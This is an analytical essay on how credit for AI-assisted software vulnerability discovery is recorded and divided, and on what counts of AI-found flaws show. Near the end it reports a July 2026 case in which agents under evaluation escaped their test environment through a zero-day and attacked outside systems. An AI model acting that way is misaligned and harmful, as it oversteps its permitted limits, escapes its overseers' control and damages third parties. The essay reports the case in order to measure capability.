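| Issuer | Records | With credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
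| Linux | 416 | 0 |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |

GitHub often has the credit information that CVE records lack. Syed found 238 of GitHub's CVE records that credited no one, even though GitHub's own web page publicly credited someone. Credits also disappear later, because the US government's vulnerability database has no field for them in the data it offers to other software. Syed traced 43 credited records into that database, and none kept its credits.

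Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, replied that issuers may leave the field empty because the format does not require it. He wrote that one reason they do so is "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when someone tries to fill it in.

This limits any attempt to count AI discoveries from the records. Lbath and colleagues found 268 records naming an AI system as finder in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. AI-credited records made up 2.4 to 2.8 percent of all records in each quarter of 2026. They call the count a lower bound because most records name no tool. Only 43 percent of the 2026 records name any finder, and AI's share of those would be at most about 6 percent.

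The count also mixes different kinds of discovery. Lbath and colleagues include a record if its credits, or a list published by a laboratory or vendor, name an AI system or its operator. A flaw that an AI system found unattended therefore counts the same as one it found with the help of an expert's hint. A flaw that an operator's staff found largely by hand could also be counted.

### Linux tags for AI help

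The Linux kernel project tried a more specific label. Developers record who contributed to a change in short tagged lines in its description. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the project's rules for AI assistance arrived with Linux 7.0 and included an "Assisted-by" tag. The tag originally listed the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools.

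In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, had the model's name removed from the tag, which then recorded only that someone had used a language model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that the name gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information.

Other developers wanted to know what the model had done. In a message that Brauner answered, one suggested adding a comment such as "translate commit message" or "generate some test cases". Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily fill in such details itself, for example by listing "triage, tests". His version comes closest to recording the information needed to assign credit, because it lists the steps separately.

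Layton proposed abolishing the tag, arguing that not everyone used it and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information. Kroah-Hartman objected that it was already useful in the parts of the kernel he looks after. By October the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

They still want to know how a developer produced a change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes an LWN report that suggests putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Cover letters aren't kept in the code's permanent history, so anyone who later wants to count AI contributions will have to search old emails. The blog complains that this will make it harder to tell whether a defect came from AI-written code.

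The tag applied to the fix and never recorded discovery. A person may find a flaw that an AI system repairs, or the reverse. Copy Fail's fix, for instance, credits Lee for the report, but no tag exists for what Xint Code did.

A human name in these records is also weak evidence of human discovery. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person can certify a change, and an AI assistant "must never send anything itself". Every report therefore arrives under a person's name, even if the AI system did all the work. Under the same rules, an assistant should try to reproduce each non-trivial bug, write a fix, and state what it could not build or test. These steps help maintainers judge whether a report is correct, but not who deserves credit for it.

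AI involvement also affects how kernel bug reports are handled. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that AI-found bugs now go through the public process without a period of secrecy, because different people's AI systems find the same bugs so quickly. A researcher who wants time for a private fix now has a reason to play down the AI's role, while a company selling an AI tool has a reason to emphasize it.

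### What a report needs to disclose

Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool behind a discovery, and that people who use AI systems publish how many targets and reports each result came from. The cases suggest a longer list. To let others judge the credit, a report on an AI-assisted discovery should give:

1. The target, who chose it and why, and how many other targets the operator tried.
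2. The code the system could read, who selected it, and whether that person already knew or suspected where the flaw was.
3. The complete prompt, including standing instructions and any advice about this target.
4. The model's exact version, the end date of its training data, and whether it had internet access.
5. The harness and its tools, who built them, and whether anyone adjusted them after earlier runs on the same target.
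6. The number of runs, how many found the flaw, and the total cost, including failed runs.
7. Every human intervention during the run, including answers to the system's questions and equipment supplied at its request.
8. The number of findings before any person looked at them, how many the reviewers rejected, and how many were duplicates.
9. Who or what proved the flaw and judged its severity.

None of the cases meets all nine. Heelan comes close, but he did not say how many of his 100 runs reported the new flaw. Anthropic has published the best accuracy figures, but it only paraphrased its prompt and gave no success rate for individual files.

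A company may have good reasons to withhold a harness it sells or the details of an unfixed flaw, but most of the list is numbers and names, which reveal neither. Some of it would fit in the existing records. According to lmodel, the name or description in a CVE credit can run to 4,096 characters, enough to state that a named person chose the code and wrote a hint, and that a named system found the flaw in the third of twenty runs. Filling in the roles need not be difficult. Syed found that the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a programming language, had done it for all 18 of its records, using a free program.

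## Whether credit for a joint discovery can be divided

If an operator published all nine of these items, including the number of failed runs, readers would know who did what, but not how much credit each contributor should get. Deciding that requires a rule for turning contributions into shares. Law, machine-learning research and game theory each offer one.

### Three ways to measure a contribution

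Under the but-for test, a contribution counts as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, critics consider it too broad, too narrow, or both.

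For vulnerabilities, the test is too broad because the programmer who wrote a flaw was also necessary for its discovery. Courts exclude such remote causes by also requiring "proximate cause". The test is also too narrow, because if two people would each have found the flaw alone, neither was necessary. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so the test gives both zero credit. Kernel developers now face the same situation when several people's AI systems find the same bug in quick succession.

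Courts depart from the but-for test when each of two acts was enough to cause the harm. They usually hold both people liable, but if one act took effect before the other could, only the person behind that act is liable. Bug bounties follow a similar rule when they treat later reports as duplicates.

Marginal contribution quantifies the but-for comparison by measuring how much better the result is with a contributor than without. Researchers usually measure it by ablation. In the earlier photo-library example, the harness's marginal contribution was five flaws with the weak model but only two with the strong one.

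Components within a harness can also change each other's value. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested five optional components of AI agents on question answering, scored from 0 to 1. One was "reflection", in which a small model evaluates its own work after each step. Adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193. When the agent also had instructions for step-by-step reasoning, adding reflection barely changed the score, from 0.215 to 0.220.

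The Shapley value averages over such situations. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published it in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the contributors join a group one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely. Each contributor gets the improvement that follows when they join, averaged over all the orders:

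φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here i is the contributor, Pᵢ is the set of people or components that joined before i, v is the result that a group can achieve, and E is the average over all orders of joining.

The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up to the total result, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who never changes the result gets nothing. It is the only rule that meets these three conditions and also makes each contributor's credit for several tasks combined equal the sum of their credit for each task.

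### A hint and an AI system

Suppose an operator hints to an AI system that it should check caption lengths in the photo library. The hint alone finds nothing. The AI system alone finds the flaw with probability p, and with the hint it finds the flaw for certain. There are only two orders to average:

| Order | AI's contribution | Hint's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then hint | p | 1 − p |
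| Hint first, then AI | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | (1 + p)/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

The AI system and the hint each get half of the credit if the AI could never find the flaw alone, and the hint gets nothing if the AI always would. Measuring only how much the chance of discovery falls when one of them is removed would give the AI 1 and the hint 1 − p, where p is the AI's chance of finding the flaw alone. Unless p is 1, these shares add up to more than the credit for one flaw.

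The value of p depends on the budget. Say that a run without the hint succeeds 1 percent of the time and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in n runs is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which gives these shares:

| Runs the operator can afford | p | AI's share | Hint's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

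Only the budget differs between rows, so a claim that the AI deserves 82 percent of the credit means little without the budget. The model and the hint are the same throughout. The person who pays for the extra runs gets no share unless the calculation includes the money as a third contributor.

Assuming that runs are independent can overstate the value of repeating them. A model may misread the same code the same way every time, as several models seem to have done when the blogger gave them Copy Fail's prompt. In that case, p stays low no matter how many runs the operator buys.

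A hint finds nothing alone, but the expert who wrote it might have found the flaw without the AI. If the probability of that is h, the AI's share becomes (1 + p − h)/2 and the expert's (1 − p + h)/2. With p at 0.63 and h at 0.5, the AI gets 0.57 and the expert 0.43. Im's account of Copy Fail gives neither p nor h.

### The price of narrowing the code

Shares of credit don't show how much work a contribution saved. For narrowing the code, the saving can be calculated from the success rates Heelan published for his known flaw, 8 percent on the smaller selection of code and 1 percent on the larger one. If each run has a success rate of r, the number of runs needed for at least an even chance of finding the flaw is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ is at least 0.5.

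| | Smaller selection | Larger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 8% | 1% |
| Runs for a 50% chance | 9 | 69 |
| Input per run | 27,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Total input | 243,000 tokens | 6,900,000 tokens |

If Heelan had not narrowed the selection, o3 would have had to process about 28 times as much text for the same chance of success. Heelan would also have had more false reports to read, probably dozens from 69 runs on the larger selection instead of two or three from nine runs on the smaller one.

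Narrowing clearly saved a lot of computing, but the factor of 28 is very uncertain because the 1 percent comes from a single find. With one success in 100 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. Even if the 8 percent is exactly right, the factor could be as low as 5 or higher than 1,000.

The price also applies only to the flaw that Heelan already knew. His smaller selection of code made that flaw much cheaper to find, but it did not contain the log-off handler, where o3 later found the zero-day. More runs on that selection would therefore not have found the zero-day.

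### Necessary contributors, skill and grouping

Under the but-for test, two contributors who were both necessary each get full credit. Courts accept this apparent double counting when they assign liability. If several people's acts were all needed to cause a harm, each person can be liable for all of it. Credit for a discovery can work the same way, since two people can both truthfully call themselves its discoverers. They need to divide the credit only if they are sharing something limited, such as a bounty payment.

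The Shapley value would split that payment equally. Shapley illustrates this with gloves that are worth a dollar a pair and nothing separately. If one person has a left glove and another has a right, each gets 50 cents. If two people have right gloves and only one has a left, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the others get about 17 cents each.

An expert's share of the credit for a hint can depend on how many AI systems could use it. Under the Shapley value, if only one system can use the hint and needs it to find the vulnerability, the hint gets half of the credit. If a second system could use it equally well, the hint's share rises to two-thirds, although the hint itself hasn't changed. The spread of capable models would therefore increase the expert's share as long as the models still needed the hint.

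These shares ignore skill and effort. Lee's observation came from earlier research on attacking the kernel, but the fact he passed on was also in the kernel's documentation. Someone who copied it from there at random would have received the same share. That is a serious weakness in a measure of credit, though not in a measure of what made the search succeed.

The result also depends on how one groups the contributors, as Sempere shows with government agencies in a vaccination campaign. In the photo-library example, if the model and the harness count as two contributors, neither of which can find anything without the other, the hint's share falls from (1 − p)/2 to (1 − p)/3, or from 0.18 to 0.12 with a budget of 100 runs. A company could therefore increase its product's share of the credit by listing the product's parts separately.

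A share can be negative. In Liu's experiment, instructions to plan ahead had a Shapley value of −0.029 because on average they made the agent worse. A misleading hint would also have a negative value if it lowered the chance of finding the flaw. A negative value helps an engineer decide what to remove, but it is hard to interpret as credit.

### The experiments the calculation needs

Calculating exact Shapley values for n contributors means testing 2ⁿ combinations. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components, and a sixth component would have doubled the number. The study took more than 32,000 evaluations on short questions and school mathematics problems, which cost far less to run than searches of an operating system.

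An approximate division of credit may sometimes be enough. In Liu's main test, a formula that gave each component one fixed effect accounted for about 92 percent of the variation among the 32 scores, but this was probably because access to tools mattered far more than anything else. Such a formula would not fit well if a hint and a model depended on each other.

Researchers also have to decide what it means to run a system "without" a component. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to parts of AI agents, such as planning and reflection, by replacing a default version of each part with the version under test. The resulting shares therefore measure improvement over the default rather than over having no such part. A harness built around a language model may not run without one, so its builders would need to choose a weaker model as the baseline, and that choice would affect the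 stronger model's share.

Published experiments on vulnerability discovery often lack one of the runs needed to calculate Shapley values. Riegler and colleagues, for example, found that their small model triggered no flaws by itself, but they did not report a result for their pipeline without the model. The model's Shapley value is zero if the pipeline would have found all nine planted flaws without it, and 4.5 flaws, half of the total, if the pipeline would have found none.

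Researchers can make such comparisons when they plan for them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws for which companies had paid bounties. The agents received different amounts of information, from nothing about the flaw to a description of it, and succeeded more often with more information.

OpenAI's Codex agent, using o3, produced a working attack for 12.5 percent of the flaws when it had to find them itself and 47.5 percent when it was given a description of the flaw. A description alone produces no attacks, so the Shapley value divides the 47.5 points into 30 for the agent and 17.5 for the description, or 63 and 37 percent of the total. This split is only a rough illustration because the agent could succeed with any of the system's listed flaws when it had no description, but had to exploit the described flaw when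 it had one.

The division also depends on treating a working attack as the result. If the result is only identifying the flaw, the description alone is enough, and the agent's share falls to about 6 percent, assuming it could identify only the flaws it managed to exploit. People may therefore agree on every fact but disagree about credit because they have different ideas of what the discovery was.

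### The comparison with fuzzers

Someone who finds a flaw with a fuzzer usually gets the credit, and the fuzzer is mentioned at most as a tool. Their causal contributions don't explain this custom. If the person's fuzzing harness and the fuzzer were both necessary to find the flaw, the Shapley value would assign half the credit to each.

The custom makes more sense as recognition for understanding the flaw, because a person traditionally had to work out what the fuzzer's crash meant.

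A language model can do that work too. In his original post, Heelan wrote that such models are "far more similar to a human code auditor" than to fuzzers, although he later compared their repeated runs to a fuzzer's attempts.

One way to decide when the fuzzer comparison fails is to ask who could first explain what was wrong with the code. For the log-off flaw, this was o3. For Copy Fail, it was apparently Xint Code, although Lee had suspected the general area. When a fuzzer triggers a crash, someone else has to work out the cause, and this may now be an agent, as in the Linux kernel crash that Bajaj and colleagues describe.

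Some systems that use language models still belong with fuzzers. Riegler and colleagues point out that in tools like Fuzz4All, the model generates inputs but the fuzzer determines the search strategy. The model may contribute a great deal to the result without flagging any particular piece of code as possibly wrong. The operator of such a system has much the same claim to credit as the user of an ordinary fuzzer.

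When a model forms its own hypothesis and turns out to be right, its operator may learn of the flaw from the model. Listing the model only as a "tool" omits that the idea came from it. The operator can still deserve a great deal of credit for setting up the search or recognising a true report among many false ones.

### Causal share, praise and responsibility

A causal share measures how much difference a contributor made. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) cautions that the number can rank causes, but its value may have no meaning. It is sensible to read the shares of 0.82 and 0.18 as a ranking. Under the stated assumptions, the AI made more difference than the hint, but this does not mean it carried out 82 percent of the discovery.

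Praise depends on more than causal contribution. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) similarly distinguishes a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome, which it defines in causal terms, from the blame that person deserves. A voter on the winning side is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Every winning vote is decisive at 6–5, but at 11–0 five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive. By this reasoning, an AI system is less responsible for finding a flaw that many other systems would also have found.

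In their account, blame also depends on what the person knew, and it seems reasonable to treat praise the same way. Lee deserves more praise for recognising that splice() was worth investigating than he would for mentioning it by chance, even though the prompt and its causal share would have been the same. None of these calculations can determine whether a model can deserve praise at all, but a vulnerability record can list o3 as having identified a flaw without settling that question.

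Dividing blame by causal contribution can also give strange results. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats the objection that whoever contributes most to a task may then get most of the blame, which may not match people's intuitions. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw and writes a working attack, and the operator publishes the attack before the maintainers can fix the flaw. The AI system did most of the work, but the operator decided to publish.

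Responsibility, in the everyday sense of having to answer for the consequences, depends more on control than on causal share. This principle is behind Riegler and colleagues' proposal that harness builders should assess their systems, because the builder controls a system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. If a software project receives a false report, the operator who decided to send it would normally be responsible, even if a model wrote every word. American tort law sometimes divides liability by the strength of each person's causal connection to the harm, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the division also depends on how much each person was at fault.

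## What a count of AI-found vulnerabilities shows about unassisted capability

Companies rarely publish shares of credit for the flaws their AI systems find. They publish totals, such as Anthropic's thousands of zero-days or the 948 Linux flaws that an OpenAI model found and exploited. It is tempting to read such a total as a measure of what a model can do unaided. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The flaws are real and new.
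2. The AI system found them.
3. Nobody had to help it find them.
4. Therefore, the count measures what the model can do unaided.

### Testing the premises

The first premise mostly holds for Mythos Preview, apart from duplicates. A flaw can also stop being new while it waits for a human reviewer. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, but some may have been unknown when the model found them.

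The second premise is often true, but an "AI system" can include much besides a model. In the Simula pipeline, for example, text patterns and a fuzzer performed most of the work. The argument also moves from a premise about a system to a conclusion about a model.

The third premise is the most problematic. People helped in every case, so the important questions are how much of the answer their help contained and whether someone would have to provide that help again for the next target.

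| Human help | Example | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a well-known program | Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Almost none |
| Compiling the program | Mythos Preview | Little, unless the claim is that no operator was needed |
| Paying for many runs | Mythos Preview | The count partly reflects the budget |
| Building a harness for all targets | XBOW | The count measures the system, not the model alone |
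| Tuning the prompts to one type of flaw | Nano-analyzer | The count is informative mainly about that type |
| Pointing to a recent change | AI Cyber Challenge | Weakens it, because the search was smaller |
| Passing on an observation about this code | Copy Fail | Breaks it, unless a run without the observation also succeeds |
| Handing over the flawed function | Fort's first test | Breaks it |
| Removing false reports | XBOW | Depends on how many people removed |

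Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not quite follow. Two companies with equally good models could publish very different totals if one searched ten times as much code. A total also omits the flaws the model missed.

### Five hundred hours once, or two hours for every flaw

The kind of setup matters. Suppose Team A spends 500 hours building a harness that then searches any program without further help. Team B's experts spend two hours preparing for each flaw, isolating risky functions and writing hints about them.

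| Flaws found | Team A, total hours | Team A, per flaw | Team B, total hours | Team B, per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5 hours | 200 | 2 hours |
| 250 | 500 | 2 hours | 500 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30 minutes | 2,000 | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3 minutes | 20,000 | 2 hours |

Both teams may announce 1,000 flaws, but to find another 1,000, Team A needs only more computing and more software to search, while Team B needs another 2,000 hours from people who know where to look. At that rate, if Team B has five experts who can each spare 1,500 hours a year, it cannot find more than 3,750 flaws a year, however fast or cheap the model becomes. Its total also partly measures the experts' skill at spotting risky code.

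Team A spends less human time per flaw than Team B only once it has found more than 250 flaws. A company that has built an elaborate harness and announced a dozen finds has therefore not yet saved much work. Team A's total also cannot grow forever, because the team may run out of suitable software or need to adapt the harness to new kinds.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on real totals. Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate findings on November 2, 2026. At Team B's pace of two hours of expert preparation for each, these would have taken about 76,000 hours, or a year's work for some 50 people, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic did this. But two hours of preparation for each of the 680 projects to which it has reported flaws would have taken one person less than a year. A large count can therefore make it implausible that experts gave a hint for every flaw, but it doesn't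 rule out that they helped with every project.

Models are also starting to do the preparation for each target themselves. PentesterLab (2026) describes how GPT-5.5-Cyber examined the compression library zlib in a joint project of OpenAI and Trail of Bits. The model rated another reading of such heavily reviewed code as unlikely to be productive. It compiled versions with crash checkers, reused the library's existing tests as starting inputs, and wrote fuzzing harnesses for about a dozen entry points. When a model does this preparation, the number of experts no longer limits how many programs it can search.

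### How triage limits the total

Both hypothetical teams still need people to check the results. Suppose each check takes three hours and 90 percent of the candidates are real. Confirming 1,000 flaws then takes about 3,300 hours, which brings Team A's total to roughly 3,800 hours and Team B's to 5,300. Team B used four times as much labour as Team A before triage, but only 1.4 times as much with triage included. A team with ten reviewers who each work 30 hours a week can confirm 90 flaws a week, no matter how many more its model finds.

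Three hours may be too low an estimate, since Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, puts the work at "hours to days per issue". In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) adds that better reports take longer to assess, but that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in its own programme. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of its candidates by November, and Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

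A search that takes little setup can still need a lot of human work afterwards. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes three ways that staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for configuration mistakes in their own cloud platform. Asking a coding agent to review the source code was the easiest to start but took the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort through many exaggerated reports. The two methods that needed more preparation gave clearer results.

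Setup for each target can also reduce triage. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30 percent across its products when using Mythos and two other models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. A count of vulnerabilities from that search would partly reflect the company's knowledge of its own systems.

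### What a novice can do with a model

People draw three different conclusions from large counts of AI-found vulnerabilities: that novices can now find them, that experts have become much faster, or that agents no longer need an operator. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. The ideal experiment for novices would randomly assign them to search real software for unknown flaws with or without AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with either novices or experts.

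The closest study is a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three series of challenges covering networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

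On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the study's differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder series, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests AI helped them get started. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

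The trial divided 157 people by both skill and access to AI, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is better evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable novices to carry out the harder attacks.

That finding was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

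Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but no novices took part in the second test. The researchers had also switched from chatbots to an agent when they adopted newer models, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the models. In one case, a model built on progress made by a different model.

These contest challenges also help novices because each contains a hidden piece of text, and finding it proves success. Someone searching real software, by contrast, may have only a plausible report. Anthropic's engineers without security training avoided this problem by asking for working exploits, which they could test.

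An older experiment shows what can happen without such a check. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two programs did without seeing their source code. Each participant could use a language model, typically GPT-4o or similar, on one of the two programs, chosen at random. The researchers scored each written explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the time taken.

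With AI, novices scored 0.07 points per minute, about the same rate as experts. The paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.04 in one place, which would mean they worked almost twice as fast with AI, but as 0.06 in another, so the size of the gain is doubtful.

The models were much less useful for finding flaws. Participants who used the "find vulnerability" feature more tended to score lower, although they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow that a model had suggested. Today's models are far better, but the study still illustrates that understanding a program and finding flaws in it are separate skills.

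### How much faster an expert becomes

AI helped the experts in that experiment recognise standard algorithms quickly, but they spent longer on some of the unusual code, and their overall rate did not change significantly. In the RAND trial, technical participants who completed a challenge finished 1.4 times as fast with AI, and novices finished 2.2 times as fast. Neither speed-up was statistically significant.

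Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports a larger comparison, from a contest the training company held in November 2025. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not. Its headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times as high for the AI teams. This figure averages the ratios for individual challenges, so a hard challenge that few human teams solved can raise it a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27 percent for the AI teams and 16 percent for the others, a ratio of only 1.7.

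In the top 5 percent, the AI teams' solve rate was 1.69 times that of the human-only teams, but they were about four times as fast. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. This suggests that AI gives experts speed more than new abilities. But the evidence is weak, because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI and 5 percent of 120 teams is only six.

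Some Project Glasswing partners reported a tenfold speed-up, which is far greater than any gain in these studies, and Mythos Preview is also a far stronger model. But the partners had no comparison group, and they may have put more people and computing power into the search at the same time.

Experts can also make an AI system more productive. James Kettle, research director at the web security company PortSwigger, built an autonomous system that follows his method for studying one family of web attacks. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) reports that the system generated 30,000 ideas for attacks from 138 technical specifications and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems. Kettle then rejoined the process at the stage where each finding becomes the starting point for the next, which led to several more discoveries, including a new class of vulnerability.

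Kettle's method was general setup, like Team A's harness, but he later helped during the research, so the new class of flaw was not discovered unassisted. His experience suggests that an expert can remain valuable even after automating most of the work, at least in a specialty the expert knows unusually well.

### What an agent does without an operator

Unattended runs are the best evidence of unassisted capability, but in nearly all of them people chose the target and set up the environment. In AISI's cloud exercise, an autonomous agent found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Finding it with one model cost less than £150, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But they had built the test, given the agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it what to look for.

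Agents have also gone beyond their assigned targets. Lbath and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a zero-day to leave their test environment, then attacked several systems, including some belonging to Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that agents can find and use a new flaw without anyone directing them to it, but one incident does not give a success rate. To measure that rate, researchers would have to run many agents in a closed environment, without a target or an expert-built harness, and count failures as well as successes.

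### Whether published results understate capability

These doubts may make AI look weaker than it is. On this view, any count is a lower bound, because a published result shows only what somebody has managed to get out of a model so far. AgentFlow got far more out of Opus 4.6 by improving the harness, and AISI expects a larger budget would have found more problems in its cloud platform. By November, outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of Anthropic's candidates, and many of those are presumably real.

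The count of vulnerabilities a model finds with help is a lower bound on what it can do with the best available help, but not on what it can do unaided. If the help does no harm, the model will do at least as well with it as without it, so the assisted result is an upper bound on what the same model would achieve alone with the same budget. For example, a better harness could help the Simula team's tiny model find more flaws in a harder program without changing what the model finds alone.

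Which bound matters depends on the question. Anyone estimating what skilled attackers could do should assume they will build a better harness than the published one. Measuring what happens when no expert is involved requires a run without the expert's help. The two results may be fairly close for the strongest models, as GPT-5.5's runs with a minimal prompt suggest, although a harness still selected the files in those runs.

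Human researchers use fuzzers, work on targets their employers choose and get tips from colleagues, and they still get credit for their discoveries. It would therefore be unfair to deny a model credit because it used a crash checker. But a researcher who received the vulnerable function from a colleague, with a note about where the dangerous data came from, would not get sole credit, and neither should a model given the same help.

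People also usually choose their tools and decide when to ask for advice. An agent that sets up its own fuzzer, as GPT-5.5-Cyber did for zlib, is therefore unaided in much the same sense as a human researcher, but a model that receives a hint it did not ask for is not.

A fair comparison would give both sides the same help. Riegler and colleagues describe a draft scale from Anthropic that applies this idea to rating workarounds for a model's safeguards. A workaround scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time, "in an equivalent harness, without additional expert input". Comparisons of vulnerability counts would be much more informative if they met the same two conditions.

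### Reading a headline count

The first thing to check is what the number counts. Anthropic's dashboard alone offers six totals for the same programme:

| Total on November 2, 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any triage |
| 6,376 reviewed | Candidates that outside firms had checked |
| 6,009 confirmed | Real flaws, including duplicates and some that maintainers will probably never fix |
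| 5,087 reported | Findings sent to maintainers, most of them without a firm's check |
| 3,635 acknowledged | Reports that maintainers had answered |
| 629 patched | Flaws that maintainers had fixed |

The largest number is 60 times the smallest. Multiplying the candidates by the firms' confirmation rate of 94.2 percent would give about 35,800 real flaws, but Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Anthropic also lowered three of the totals in November, mainly after finding that many of its reports were duplicates.

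Other counts use different units. Kettle's figure of 700 counts vulnerable systems. He traced the break-ins to flaws in widely used products, so the number of distinct flaws is probably much smaller.

To distinguish Team A's thousand flaws from Team B's, a reader also needs to know the number of targets and runs, the preparation done for each target, and the number of findings that people rejected. For Anthropic's programme, the published figures support the claim that Claude models, using software Anthropic provided to search projects it chose, produced about 6,000 findings, including duplicates, that outside firms judged to be real.
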